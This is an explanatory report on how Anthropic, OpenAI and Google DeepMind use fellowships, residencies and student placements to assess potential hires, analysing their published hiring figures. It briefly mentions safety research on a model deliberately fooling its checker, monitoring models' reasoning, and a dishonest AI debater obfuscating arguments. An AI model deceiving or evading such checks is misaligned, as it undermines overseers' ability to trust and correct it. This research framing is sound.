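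Anthropic can also learn about fellows from how they spend their research budgets. Each fellow has about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs, up from $10,000 at launch. A fellow could waste that money on badly designed experiments, and the programme lead's duties include tracking and approving the spending.

Many projects have more than one fellow and more than one mentor. For example, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian worked with mentors Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng on AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. A second mentor provides a second opinion, but when two fellows share a project, the mentors have to work out who did what, which they can't learn from the finished paper.

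Anthropic originally wanted every fellow to finish with a research paper as first or joint first author. It now aims for a "public output", which may be a paper or something else. In January 2026 it reported that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, but in a later advertisement for economics and policy it attributed that figure to one earlier cohort. In its autumn 2026 announcement, it said that over 65% of all fellows had published work from their fellowship. Some recent fellows may not have had time to publish, so the lower figure doesn't show that the work has got worse. But for up to a third of fellows, others at Anthropic have to rely mainly on the mentor to know how the fellow did.

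### What public tools hide

In 2024, Anthropic said that all fellowship projects would use public interfaces and open models. By January 2026, it said only that they would "primarily" do so. Fellows can use the same interface as customers to study how a model behaves, but to look inside one they need its weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's. So one project supported by MATS and the fellowship, described in Anthropic's article on the "assistant axis", mapped the personas inside several open-weights models.

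Much of this skill should carry over to work on Claude. But the mentor can't see how the fellow would handle a large codebase that hundreds of colleagues are changing at the same time, or an experiment on an unreleased model that behaves unpredictably. The fellow also doesn't work under the constraints of a product, where a safety measure has to use little compute, rarely block innocent requests and be ready by the launch date. One fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks did become part of Anthropic's safeguards, but that doesn't show whether the fellow could have done the engineering to put it there.

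Anthropic restricts access by choice, and it gives some other outsiders more. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, an October 2026 advertisement aimed at philosophers, economists, lawyers and similar experts, offers frontier Claude models and internal tools for evaluating them, even though an outside company employs these fellows too. The STEM fellowship, for scientists and engineers, also includes internal tools, according to Anthropic. Members of the new residency will work with frontier models, preferably in the San Francisco offices. These placements let staff watch people work in conditions closer to the real job, although most participants are specialists from other fields.

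### From six months to two, then four

The fellowship has changed its length twice, while growing far beyond its original size.

| | 2024 announcement | August 2025 advertisement | January 2026 advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six months | About two months, with a possible four more | Four months, with a possible extension |
| Tools | Public interfaces and open models only | External infrastructure | "Primarily" external infrastructure |
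| Intended output | A paper as first or joint first author | A public output, such as a paper | A public output, such as a paper |
| Evidence offered that fellows may be hired | Several staff began as outside collaborators | Collaborations gave "substantial evidence" about possible hires | The share of earlier fellows who received offers |

The 2025 version was a trial in two stages. Fellows started in mid or late October, and in mid-December, after about eight weeks, Anthropic decided whether each could stay until April. The decision, which was about extending the fellowship rather than offering a job, depended on "how well the collaboration is going", and the programme lead was to develop performance criteria for it.

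A staged trial ends the less promising collaborations early, which frees mentors' time for the others. Suppose Anthropic had extended half of its fellowships from two months to six. The average stay would have been 2 + (0.5 × 4) = 4 months, the same as in the fixed programme that replaced it. Mentors in the fixed programme spend four months even with fellows they already doubt. Under the staged trial, they would have spent the same total time but watched the more promising half for six months, possibly long enough to see them choose a second project.

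The drawback was the early verdict. Matching took the first week, which left about seven weeks for research. Some of the people MATS interviewed found even three months too short. An early deadline also favours projects that produce quick results. A fellow who spent six weeks building careful tools could easily look worse than one who ran a simple experiment and got lucky. Anthropic did not explain the change to four months in its January 2026 advertisement, but the change gives slow projects a better chance. A second stage is still possible through an extension, but it would start later.

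Growth in the number of fellows has also made them harder to compare. Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 people, few enough for a senior researcher to get to know them all. More than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Nobody can know that many fellows' work well, so any comparison depends on dozens of separate judgements by mentors who may have quite different standards.

### What Anthropic says about jobs

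Anthropic has told applicants from the start that it doesn't guarantee anyone a full-time offer, which leaves it free to turn down a good fellow when it has no vacancy. In August 2025, it added that external collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". This is close to an admission that the fellowship works as a trial, because it means that teams have used collaborations to judge possible hires. The lack of a guarantee is consistent with that, since employers don't promise a job at the end of a work trial.

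Anthropic went further in its advertisement for a programme lead, writing that the fellowship and similar programmes had recently led to a majority of the Alignment Science team's research papers and new hires. It had a reason to emphasise the fellowship's success to applicants, and "similar programs" could include many others. Even so, if most of the team's recruits arrive through such programmes, its managers presumably consider fellows for jobs routinely.

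The fellowship is still less clear in some ways than an ordinary work trial, because applicants don't know which vacancy they might fill, who would decide whether to hire them, or when. Outsiders can't easily learn this from past cases either. The January 2026 advertisement credits six people by name for their fellowship projects but doesn't mention whether Anthropic hired any of them.

### Fellows outside the safety teams

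Some fellows are now on trial for teams other than safety. In January 2026, Anthropic was already advertising a separate security fellowship and favoured people who had tested systems by attacking them or reported vulnerabilities. By September there were five tracks, according to a notice for students from USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school. The tracks were safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and machine learning systems and performance (making models train and run efficiently).

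In January, Anthropic advertised for people excited to move into "empirical AI safety research". In a later advertisement covering several tracks, it asked only for an interest in "empirical AI research", though it still wanted people who would consider a full-time job at the company. A mentor on the reinforcement learning track may want someone to make Claude more capable, and could be delighted with a fellow whom a safety team would not hire.

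Work with public tools may also reveal less about fellows on the systems track. A safety researcher can do realistic experiments on an open model, but an engineer hired to make Claude run faster will spend most of the day in Anthropic's private code, on its particular chips. If systems fellows have the same access limits as other fellows, their mentors will see work that is less representative of the job.

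## How do OpenAI's residency and safety fellowship differ as trials?

Anthropic's fellowship combines safety research with a fair chance of a job, while OpenAI has split the two between separate programmes. Its residency can lead to a job, but often on a team that doesn't work on safety. Its Safety Fellowship is entirely about safety, but OpenAI announced it without mentioning jobs.

OpenAI's residency combined two earlier programmes, Fellows and Scholars, in 2022. Jackie Hehir, the residency's manager, explained in an August 2024 information session that Fellows came from neighbouring sciences and Scholars were pursuing doctorates or other higher degrees (OpenAI, 2025).

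### How the residency tests people

Hehir looks for research experience in another field but requires no particular degree or job history. OpenAI has even hired professional poker players because they were good at statistics. She described the technical bar as "at parity with a full-time member of staff", but residents have different interviews that concentrate on mathematics and coding. The interviews for permanent staff would have favoured people already trained in machine learning, which would have defeated the purpose of the programme. OpenAI can't tell from the residents' interviews whether a good physicist will become a good AI researcher, so it has to find out during the six months.

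Hehir asks candidates what interests them and then looks for a team with similar needs. Some teams can't host because they have no room for a new resident or permanent employee. OpenAI also gave up fixed start dates, partly because they didn't fit the teams' hiring needs. A team that hosts a resident therefore probably had room to grow, at least when the residency began, so a good resident is less likely than a good Anthropic fellow to find that the team has no vacancy. Hehir also told applicants that residents don't compete with one another for a single job. Their prospects still depend on more than their work, since OpenAI wrote in its 2026 advertisement that it would consider residents for full-time roles according to "performance and business needs".

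Residents spend their first 60 to 90 days working closely with a mentor on an initial project. The team then assigns them a larger project, which Hehir called "mission-critical". They are expected to work on it independently, with the mentor acting as a coach. They present their work halfway through and again at the end. OpenAI therefore has three or four months to see how a resident works without close supervision. Hiring managers told MATS they struggled to judge this from a three-month project. However, the team assigns the larger project too, so the residency doesn't test the ability to find a good question any better than Anthropic's fellowship does.

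Hart Andrin, a former resident who came from quantitative research at hedge funds, told the session that people on other teams generally assumed residents were permanent staff. Andrin thought the most important quality for a resident was being "scrappy". Many people at OpenAI change the same software at once, so things often break, and a resident can lose days or weeks unless they quickly find whoever made the change or turn the problem into one they can solve. A mentor whose fellow works with public tools rarely sees how the fellow handles such problems. Hehir and Andrin were promoting the programme, but the terms in OpenAI's advertisements fit their account.

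OpenAI has become more explicit about using the residency to select people, while promising them less. On its website as of August 2025, OpenAI said it made full-time offers to residents "who perform well". In the 2026 advertisement, it called the programme a "talent discovery engine" and required residents to be open to a permanent job, but said only that some might be considered for one. It also began recruiting hackers and startup founders, and put more weight on how fast people learn.

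That advertisement came down on 6 January 2026. By August, the residency's old web address led to *Pioneering research on the path to AGI*, a general page about OpenAI's research. OpenAI does not seem to have advertised a 2027 residency by early December 2026. It may have paused or ended the programme, or it may be late in advertising.

### How often residents go into safety work

Dan Mossing is the clearest case of a resident who went into safety work. Mossing was a neuroscientist before the residency and now leads OpenAI's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, according to MATS's *Dan Mossing*. Mossing's main interest, according to the profile, is simple, practical methods "targeted at making models safer". Mossing also supervises newcomers through MATS, and so now judges other people's trial work. In one project that MATS lists, the fellow would train models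 by reinforcement learning on several kinds of prompt, with either the same reward for all of them or a different reward for each. The fellow would then test whether the two sets of models generalise differently, and whether their internal representations explain why.

The other known cases are less helpful. Andrin joined the Frontiers team, which is not a safety team. OpenAI's website also quotes Tyna Eloundou as a former resident but doesn't say which team Eloundou joined. When OpenAI launched the residency, it named three people who had come through the older programmes. Jonathan Ward was about to join its Alignment team, Christine McLeavey managed the Multimodal team, and Christina Kim was an engineer on the Applied AI team. These cases show that some participants join safety teams and others don't, but they can't be used to estimate how many do, because OpenAI chose which people to showcase.

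OpenAI has not published a breakdown of residents by team. Hehir said that some applicants are passionate about safety and that she takes such interests into account, but she also described a research organisation whose work ranged from image and video generation to the models behind ChatGPT. She expected to hire a little over 30 residents in 2024. If one in ten had joined a safety team, the programme would have supplied about three safety researchers that year. The true share could easily be higher or lower, but the residency would be a major source of safety staff only if a large part of its intake joined safety teams.

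Residents on other teams may still learn skills that a safety team could use. Andrin's example of a typical project was work that OpenAI had published as *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Researchers had a model write many solutions to a maths problem, trained a second model to judge whether each step was correct, and picked the solution that the second model rated highest. OpenAI's safety researchers build similar checkers. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists, as one example project, an evaluator that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests for extra permissions. A resident who had trained the maths checker would know much of what that job requires, and a safety team could ask colleagues how the resident had done. The team would still have to find out whether the resident cared about safety or had thought about how a model might deliberately fool its checker.

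### How the fellowship tests people

The Safety Fellowship is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. In early December 2026, a little past halfway, OpenAI did not appear to have published the first fellows' names or projects. It has also released no results, so any assessment has to be based on the programme's design.

Applications closed on 3 May 2026, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by 25 July. Scholars World, a scholarship listings website, reposted what seems to be the text of the application form. The text is probably genuine, because Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* (2026) attributes some of the same sentences to OpenAI. The repost lists three stages: a review of the application and references, technical tests and interviews, and a live interview with possible mentors. According to the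 repost, applicants needed to code well in Python and make progress on vague problems, but they didn't need a doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience.

Fellows work about 40 hours a week, or roughly 830 hours in total before holidays. A resident would work about 1,000 hours in six months, so the two trials are similar in length. They differ more in who sees the work. Residents come into the San Francisco office three days a week, according to Hehir. Fellows can work remotely or from Constellation's workspace in Berkeley, and their mentors are based across the bay in San Francisco. OpenAI gives fellows credits for its public interface and help with computing costs, but no access to its internal systems. It expects them to produce a "substantial research output" by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) or a dataset.

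OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who would choose the projects. Its safety researchers also supervise people through MATS, where most fellows work on something that fits their mentor's existing research. Nine of the 16 possible mentors named in the reposted form are also on MATS's tentative list, including Micah Carroll and Tomek Korbak. If these mentors run both programmes the same way, OpenAI's fellows will mostly extend a mentor's ideas, as fellows do at Anthropic.

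### What OpenAI can find out from each

| What OpenAI might want to know | Residency | Safety Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person learn AI research quickly? | Yes, since most residents come from other fields | Only if the fellow arrives with little experience |
| Can they cope with OpenAI's own code? | Yes | No |
| Do they want to work on safety? | Only if a safety team hosts them | To a large extent, since they applied for it |
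| Can they produce research that outsiders can check? | Not if the project stays confidential | Yes, from the paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Can they find a good research question? | Not directly, because the team assigns the projects | Depends on how much the mentor decides |
| How many staff can judge them? | The team and anyone who attends the presentations | Probably one mentor or a few |

Access to internal systems matters especially for some safety work. The projects that OpenAI's researchers describe to MATS applicants include studies that monitor a model's written reasoning and use data from OpenAI's products to build tests. A resident on the same team could do all of this work. A fellow without internal access could test the method on an open model, but someone at OpenAI would have to run it on the product data. The mentor would then learn whether the fellow can design a good monitor,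 but not whether they notice when it fails on millions of messy conversations.

The fellowship is a better test of whether someone wants to do safety research. A fellow has chosen to spend nearly five months on it, and the mentor can watch which problems hold their attention. A resident may have applied because they wanted to work at OpenAI and would have been happy on any team. But an ambitious applicant could also see the fellowship as a way into the company, so a mentor might learn more from what a fellow does when a safety question turns dull or a more fashionable topic comes along.

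Lazear's argument for hiring workers whose productivity is uncertain requires the employer to learn things about them that rivals don't know. OpenAI can do this with its residents because their work is confidential. Hehir called much of the research "extraordinarily confidential", so another lab may have little to judge a resident by except the resident's own account and a reference. OpenAI has less of an advantage with its fellows because rivals can read what they publish, as they can with Anthropic's fellows.

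A strong fellow can't easily move on to the residency to be tested on internal systems. In 2024, Hehir advised people whose main research was already in AI to apply for permanent jobs instead. Someone who has just spent five months on AI safety research might well fall into that group, although the 2026 advertisement was broader. A fellow who wants to stay would more likely go through ordinary hiring, with a reference from an OpenAI mentor but no record of working in OpenAI's code.

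### Research support or a recruiting pool?

Most of the coverage treated the fellowship as funding for outside research. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, described the company as expanding its safety work "beyond its walls". OpenAI's announcement supports this view. In it, the company asks for work relevant to the wider research community, welcomes people from social science, privacy and human-computer interaction, and lists ethics among its priorities. This scope is broader than a typical safety team's hiring needs.

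OpenAI announced the fellowship a few hours after Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, which both worked on risks from very advanced AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* took a more hostile view of the programme, arguing that it directs outsiders towards safety questions "at arm's length" and does nothing to restore the company's own safety teams.

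The timing is weak evidence because OpenAI could hardly have recruited mentors and arranged a workspace and an application process in a few hours, though it could have chosen that day to publish. The concern about replacing staff with outsiders is more serious, because fellows without internal access can't check an unreleased model or object to a launch from inside the company. But OpenAI still employs safety researchers, 18 of its staff are on MATS's list of mentors, and the fellowship takes up some of their time. Whether the fellowship replaces staff depends on how many safety researchers OpenAI would have hired without it, which nobody outside the company knows.

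It is also possible that OpenAI wants a pool of people it can recruit later. According to the reposted form, applicants should be "excited to transition into full-time empirical AI safety research", and the selection process resembles hiring, with references, technical tests and an interview with the mentor. If OpenAI only wanted to pay for outside research, it could award grants, which would take much less staff time.

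OpenAI's safety fellowship closely resembles Anthropic's, which has led to many job offers, and even the computing budget is about the same. This is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions, because both companies work with Constellation, which could explain much of the similarity. Anthropic asks for fellows who would consider a full-time job at the company, but the reposted form for OpenAI's fellowship has no such request. That difference may be better evidence, unless the repost left the request out.

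Constellation's own *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, for a safety fellowship that also runs from September 2026 to February 2027, reports that over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, some of them at OpenAI. OpenAI's fellowship is new and has no such record to advertise, but OpenAI could still have written that it would consider fellows for jobs, as it did for residents. It may not have wanted to raise hopes during a pilot, or it may have had no plans to hire.

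These purposes are compatible, and Anthropic openly pursues both. A few hires in 2027 wouldn't show that OpenAI meant to recruit, since any team might offer a job to an outsider who impressed it. A better test would be to compare OpenAI's fellows with the MATS fellows who share their mentors. If OpenAI hired its own fellows much more often, and the two groups had similar experience, the fellowship would look like a recruiting route. If it hired both at about the same rate, the mentors' opinions would probably matter more than the programme. Astra fellows would be a useful second comparison because they work on similar topics over the same months.

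OpenAI's next steps could provide earlier clues about its purpose. If it plans to recruit, it might offer promising fellows an extension with internal access, or ask the next applicants whether they would take a job at the company. If it mainly wants to support outside research, it might help fellows continue their projects elsewhere after February and make it easy for them to publish results that reflect badly on its models.

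## Can a Google DeepMind student researcher be hired from the role?

Google tells its student researchers plainly that their role doesn't lead directly to a job, whereas OpenAI left that possibility open for its Safety Fellowship. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2026*, an American advertisement, labels the role "non-conversion eligible", as the autumn version did. Former student researchers can still apply for a permanent job later, and by then somebody on the team may know their work well.

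### The rule and where it applies

Google applies the rule at every degree level, since its *Student Researcher, BS/MS, Fall 2026* advertisement has the same label. American doctoral advertisements describe the role as "intended for" students who won't be seeking full-time work, while the Canadian version describes it as "best suited for" them. Both versions give the same reason, so the rule is probably the same in Canada despite the softer wording.

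Google doesn't explain why it has the rule. It prefers student researchers who will return to their degrees, and most of them couldn't start a permanent job without dropping out. The rule may also make students easier to place. OpenAI's residency manager had to find teams with room for a new employee. A Google team can take a student without having a job to offer at the end.

Google DeepMind does mention one possible next step in *Master Level Student Researcher, France*, which advertised six-month placements starting in spring 2026. These could lead, though not automatically, to a doctorate supervised jointly by the company and a French university. A doctorate would give the company's researchers years to get to know the student. However, the placements were in its Frontier AI unit, and the advertisement doesn't mention safety research.

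### Can a research intern convert?

Google's separate research internship, for doctoral students in their penultimate year, has no such label. Its postings for summer 2027 neither rule out a full-time job nor promise to consider interns for one. Interns can probably convert to full-time jobs, since these postings omit a sentence that Google repeats across its student researcher advertisements. The timing would also suit an offer, because an intern could finish their doctorate and start work in 2028.

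| | Student researcher (doctoral) | Research intern (doctoral) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of degree | Any year | Penultimate year |
| Length | Flexible, but 12 to 24 weeks at Google DeepMind | 12 to 14 weeks |
| Weekly commitment | Flexible, but at least four days at Google DeepMind | Full time |
| US base pay (annual rate) | $113,000–150,000 | $118,000–157,000 |
| Google DeepMind named as a possible host | Yes | No |
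| Full-time job afterwards | Not directly | Not mentioned |

The fifth row is a problem for applicants who want to work on safety, because they can't tell from the internship advertisement whether the AGI Safety and Alignment Team also takes research interns. Google lists Google DeepMind among the teams that take student researchers, but the advertisement is mainly about Google Research, another part of the company.

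A student could do both placements, perhaps spending a few months with a safety team in their second year and returning to Google as an intern in their fourth. The internship would be the better route to an offer, but it might be with a team that doesn't work on safety.

### How a student reaches a safety team

Applicants send a CV and a transcript, and Google considers them for student researcher positions across all its research teams. It reviews applications as they arrive and may stop accepting them early if the projects fill up. Applicants can state a preferred location, but the advertisements don't mention a preferred team, so a student who wants to do safety research could end up on another kind of project. A student on a safety team may also have been placed there because they matched its needs, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety fellows chose to apply for safety work.

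Some hosts may look for students themselves. The undated *DeepMind Student Intern Interest Form* was meant to measure interest in internships in London on machine learning, safety, security and privacy. It asked students to describe their most exciting recent project and name someone else's project they had enjoyed reading about, explaining why. The second question is a quick test of research taste. The form doesn't name a team, and it isn't clear whether anyone got an internship through it.

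Google describes the role as flexible in length, hours and location, but Google DeepMind's terms are stricter. A student there works in person for between 48 days (12 weeks of four days) and 120 days (24 weeks of five). The longest placements are about as long as OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, and the student works alongside the host's colleagues, who can form their own opinions of the student. Google has also described student researchers' topics as open-ended and exploratory, often without the clear deliverable of a traditional internship. The host can see clearly how a student copes with a vague problem, but it is harder to compare two students.

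At least one safety team has recently hosted a student researcher. LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026) reports that Kaufmann, a doctoral student at the university, began a six-month stay with the Amplified Oversight team in London on 8 June 2026. The team is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team and studies how people can reliably oversee increasingly capable models.

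Most of the research described in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) concerns debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. A dishonest debater can cheat by breaking an easy problem into many hard ones, so its opponent can't tell where the flaw is. The team proposes letting the opponent assign a probability to each claim instead. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is unreasonable, but its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so. A host working on problems like this can see whether a student spots the next loophole or needs someone to point it out.

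The team had not published its more recent experiments on debate by July 2026. If Kaufmann worked on them, his host knows things about his research that rival labs can't learn from a paper. Lazear's argument depends on this kind of private knowledge.

### How the placement can still inform hiring

Suppose a student spends part of the second year of a five-year doctorate with a safety team. The host sees how the student designs experiments, responds to criticism and works with Google's code. The student then goes back to university and, three years later, applies for an advertised job on the team. The student still has to pass the team's ordinary hiring process, but the host, who knows the team's standards, can tell colleagues what the student was like to work with.

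However, the reference will be several years old. The host may have left, and even one who remembers the student well knows only what the student could do in the second year. Because the host never had to decide whether to hire the student, they may not have formed a clear opinion or written one down. The standard written evaluation that organisations suggested to MATS would be especially useful here.

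Google also has no contractual hold on the student in the meantime. Another lab could offer the student a fellowship, a residency or a job after Google has spent months supervising them. OpenAI, by contrast, can make a good resident an offer before the residency ends.

The rule has one advantage for students, which is that leaving without an offer gives other employers no reason to doubt a Google student researcher, because the role doesn't lead directly to an offer for anyone. Some of Anthropic's fellows do receive offers, so another employer may wonder what was wrong with a fellow who left without one.

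A student may not have to finish a doctorate before applying. In July 2026, Google DeepMind advertised a research engineering job on its AGI Safety and Alignment Team. It asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, three years of software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, and experience working with research teams. Some doctoral students could meet those requirements midway through their degrees. Neel Nanda, who leads the team's interpretability research, thinks not everyone should finish a doctorate. He told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that students should leave early if a better opportunity comes along.

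The student researcher role can also help someone qualify. Its 24 weeks add less than half a year toward the three years' experience, but Google DeepMind also prefers applicants who have trained large models or done applied research on the safety of frontier systems. Few university groups can afford to train very large models, so a placement at the company may be a student's best chance to do it.

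### Who has come back?

There doesn't seem to be a well-documented case of a Google student researcher who later joined the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. The closest examples are people who interned at DeepMind or Google Brain, the two groups that merged to form Google DeepMind in 2023.

Eric Chu interned at Google Brain and at FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, completed a doctorate at MIT, and became a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Chu has worked on every generation of Gemini from 1.0 to 3.1, though not on the safety team. Through the internships, both Google and Meta had seen Chu's work first-hand.

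Stanislav Fort was a research scientist intern at DeepMind, then worked on the Alignment team at Anthropic and led the language model team at Stability AI before doing research on safety and security at Google DeepMind. The internship may have helped Fort get the later role, but by then Google DeepMind could also consider Fort's work at those two companies.

These examples show that some people return, but not how often, and Google publishes no hiring rate for its student programmes. They are also weak evidence of whether the placement got them the job, because a student good enough to win an internship at DeepMind was probably a strong candidate anyway.

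Some members of the safety team seem to have joined without a placement. Erik Jenner joined in February 2025 after a doctorate at Berkeley, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner*. At Berkeley he tested monitors that look inside a model, and at Google DeepMind he worked on monitoring models' written reasoning. Joshua Engels studied the inner workings of models during a doctorate at MIT and now works on alignment stress testing and the science of post-training, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Neither profile mentions an earlier placement at Google, though both are short enough to have left one out. If neither researcher had one, the team hired them without a student trial, perhaps partly because it could read their research, which was close to its own.

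### Mentoring people outside the company

The safety team also sees how people work by mentoring researchers outside Google, often through MATS. In February 2025, it reported that around 10 of its members did substantial outside mentoring. Over the previous year they had supervised about 50 researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

The newest figure is from July 2026, when Shah and Farquhar wrote that the team had advised over 70 pieces of outside work in two years. That average of over 35 a year may not show growth from the earlier 25, because "pieces of work" may include things other than papers and the two periods overlap. They didn't update the number of mentors or researchers. Still, the team has probably observed far more people this way than it could have hosted as students.

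Nanda does much of the mentoring. He has about 50 alumni, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. That total covers several years, though it matches the whole team's figure for one year. Wiblin says 7 of the 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored were working at major AI companies. That is 14%, but it doesn't measure how many Google DeepMind hired, because the seven could be at any of those companies, and others may have preferred a nonprofit or still been studying.

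Farquhar and Shah say that some of the people the team advised now work in safety, including "some at GDM" (Google DeepMind). This is the most direct public evidence that the team's mentoring can precede a job at the company, but they don't say how many people joined or whether a mentor's recommendation helped.

Arthur Conmy may be one example. Conmy wrote a 2023 paper with Nanda and others about a language model component that suppresses copying, and became a research engineer on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The collaboration could have served as a trial, but Conmy may already have had the job when they worked together.

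Mentoring an outside researcher tells the team less about how that person would cope inside Google than hosting a student would. Farquhar and Shah often have ideas that gain little from being done at a leading lab, and they think it can be better to pursue these outside, so outside researchers tend to get the projects that least need Google's models and code. The team said in early 2025 that small experiments take longer on Google's systems than on outside ones, and that the software libraries there break more often than those at a university. A mentor can't see how an outsider would handle these problems. But the team also used outside tools for the early stages of its own small projects, so mentors do see work that resembles part of the job.

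Outside mentoring also has a practical advantage over the student role. Someone who is no longer enrolled in a degree can't become a student researcher, but can work with a team member through MATS. If the project goes well and the team has a vacancy, that person can apply right away, while the mentor still remembers their work.

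## How many participants are hired, and what do the figures show?

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has published a hiring rate for all the participants in a programme. It most recently reported, in autumn 2026, that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company full-time. OpenAI has described its residents' chances without giving a number, and Google doesn't seem to have published anything.

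### The published figures

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies themselves, usually from material meant to attract applicants, and no outsider seems to have checked them. Anthropic posted its first figure on Twitter on 11 December 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025). Rumage (2026) later gave a range, without naming its source, in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article on the jobs site Built In.

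| Source | Date | Who counts | Out of whom | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain.News, on Anthropic's fellowship | December 2025 | Fellows hired full-time | First cohort | 40% |
| Anthropic, announcement | Winter 2025–26 | Fellows who joined full-time | First cohort | Over 40% |
| Anthropic, advertisement | January 2026 | Fellows offered a full-time job | "Previous cohorts" | Over 40% |
| Rumage, on Anthropic's fellowship | June 2026 | Fellows offered a full-time job | Previous cohorts | 25–50% |
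| Anthropic, announcement | Autumn 2026 | Fellows who joined full-time | "Past cohorts" | Over 35% |
| OpenAI, on its older programmes | Before April 2022 | More than 20 people hired full-time | All technical staff | One in six |
| OpenAI, on its residency | August 2024 | Residents who stayed full-time | All residents | "Really high", but below 100% |
| OpenAI, on its residency | August 2024 | Residents who accepted an offer | Residents with an offer | 100% |
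| Fortune, on OpenAI's residency | July 2025 | Residents offered a full-time job | Residents who perform well | Nearly all |
| Google | None | None | None | None published |

Google DeepMind gives no hiring figure for its student programme. The role by design doesn't lead directly to a job, so an ordinary conversion rate would be zero. A more useful figure would be the share of student researchers who work at Google five years later. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and Anthropic's new residency for technical leaders are too recent to have a conversion rate.

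### How many fellows has Anthropic hired?

Anthropic planned its first cohort for 10 to 15 people. If it took that many, a 40% hiring rate would mean four to six hires, and the later wording, "over 40%", would mean five to seven. In a group this small, one hire changes the rate a lot. If Anthropic hired five of 12 fellows, its rate was 42%, and one fewer hire would have made it 33%. If those 12 are treated as a random sample of the people Anthropic might admit, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate would be about 19% to 68%.

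In its January 2026 advertisement, Anthropic gave the same percentage, but for offers instead of hires, and for "previous cohorts" instead of the first. The two figures probably cover mostly the same people, because the next cohort started only in October 2025 and few of its fellows could have had an offer by January. If the figures cover the same cohort, probably nobody turned Anthropic down. For any cohort of 10 to 15 people, at most one whole number of fellows falls between 40% and 50%. If there had been more offers than hires, the offer rate would therefore have been at least 50%, and Anthropic would presumably have advertised that.

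The range that Rumage reported is harder to interpret. The offer rate may have varied between cohorts, from 25% in one to 50% in another, or Anthropic may have preferred a wide range to avoid raising hopes.

The latest figure counts the people who joined from all past cohorts. If Rumage's range covers the same cohorts, at most half of the fellows received offers and more than 35% joined, so at least 70% of those with offers accepted (35 ÷ 50).

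The drop from over 40% to over 35% is weak evidence that fellows' chances got worse, because one person could account for a gap of that size in the first cohort. Anthropic could have kept advertising the first cohort's rate. That it switched to a lower rate based on more people is a mild reason to trust the newer figure.

The number of hires has almost certainly grown. In autumn 2026, Anthropic wrote that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025, but it didn't say how many had finished. Some may still have been in the program, because a four-month cohort that started in July would run until about November, and Anthropic planned to start another in late September or October. A 35% hiring rate would mean 35 hires if 100 fellows had finished, and 70 if all 200 had. Even 35 is at least five times as many hires as came from the first cohort. It would also be much better evidence of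 the hiring rate, because the 95% interval for 35 hires out of 100 is roughly 26% to 45%.

Anthropic probably left current fellows out of the percentage, since it refers to "past cohorts". If it included them, the rate for people who had finished would be higher. For example, if 70 of 200 fellows were hired, the rate would be 35%, but if 60 of the 200 were still in the programme, the rate among the 140 who had finished would be 50%.

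Anthropic also counts fellows as hires no matter how long after the fellowship they join, so the rate for recent cohorts could still rise as more of them take jobs there. Anthropic describes these hires as working "full-time on AI safety", but some fellows are now on other tracks, such as making models run efficiently. It isn't clear whether someone from that track who joined a performance team would count.

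### How many residents does OpenAI keep?

Fortune reported that nearly every OpenAI resident who performs well receives an offer. This leaves out the residents who don't perform well, so it isn't a conversion rate. If 30 residents start, 15 do well and 14 of those get offers, Fortune's description is accurate, but only 47% of all residents got offers. The description is also accurate if 27 do well and 26 of those get offers, which is 87% of all residents. OpenAI also decides who has performed well, and if a team judges this by whether it wants to keep the resident, the statement is true by definition.

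At the August 2024 information session, Jackie Hehir, the residency's manager, told applicants that OpenAI did not aim to keep every resident because it was taking "calculated risks" on people. This makes sense for a work trial, since a lab that kept every resident would either have chosen them so cautiously that it learned nothing new from the trial, or be unwilling to let anyone go. Fortune also quotes Hehir, apparently from the same session, so its article may add little independent evidence.

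Every resident who got an offer had accepted it, so OpenAI's offer rate and joining rate were the same, but it published neither. OpenAI had probably filtered out most people who would have declined. *Residency 2025*, an advertisement from October 2024, required residents to be available for a full-time job afterwards. Hehir also turned away anyone who wanted to stay enrolled in a degree, and academics had to take formal leave from their posts.

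About 30 people a year start the residency, but not all of them necessarily get permanent jobs. This intake is consistent with Hehir's other numbers, since 30 six-month stays a year means about 15 residents at any time, and she put it at 10 to 20. OpenAI would gain 15 permanent staff a year if half of the 30 got permanent jobs, and 27 if 90% did.

When OpenAI announced the residency, it wrote that it had made more than 20 full-time hires in three years through its earlier mentorship programmes, and that these hires made up one in six of its technical staff. That implies a technical staff of at least 120 or so, and shows that OpenAI relied heavily on these programmes at the time. But participants couldn't have worked out their chances of being hired from these figures, because OpenAI didn't say how many people had taken part.

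### From "offers" to "may be considered"

In October 2024, OpenAI wrote that it expected residents to "become full time contributors" over the six months. In 2025, it promised offers to those who did well, but for 2026 it said only that some "may be considered". Residents also no longer had to be available for a job afterwards, only open to one.

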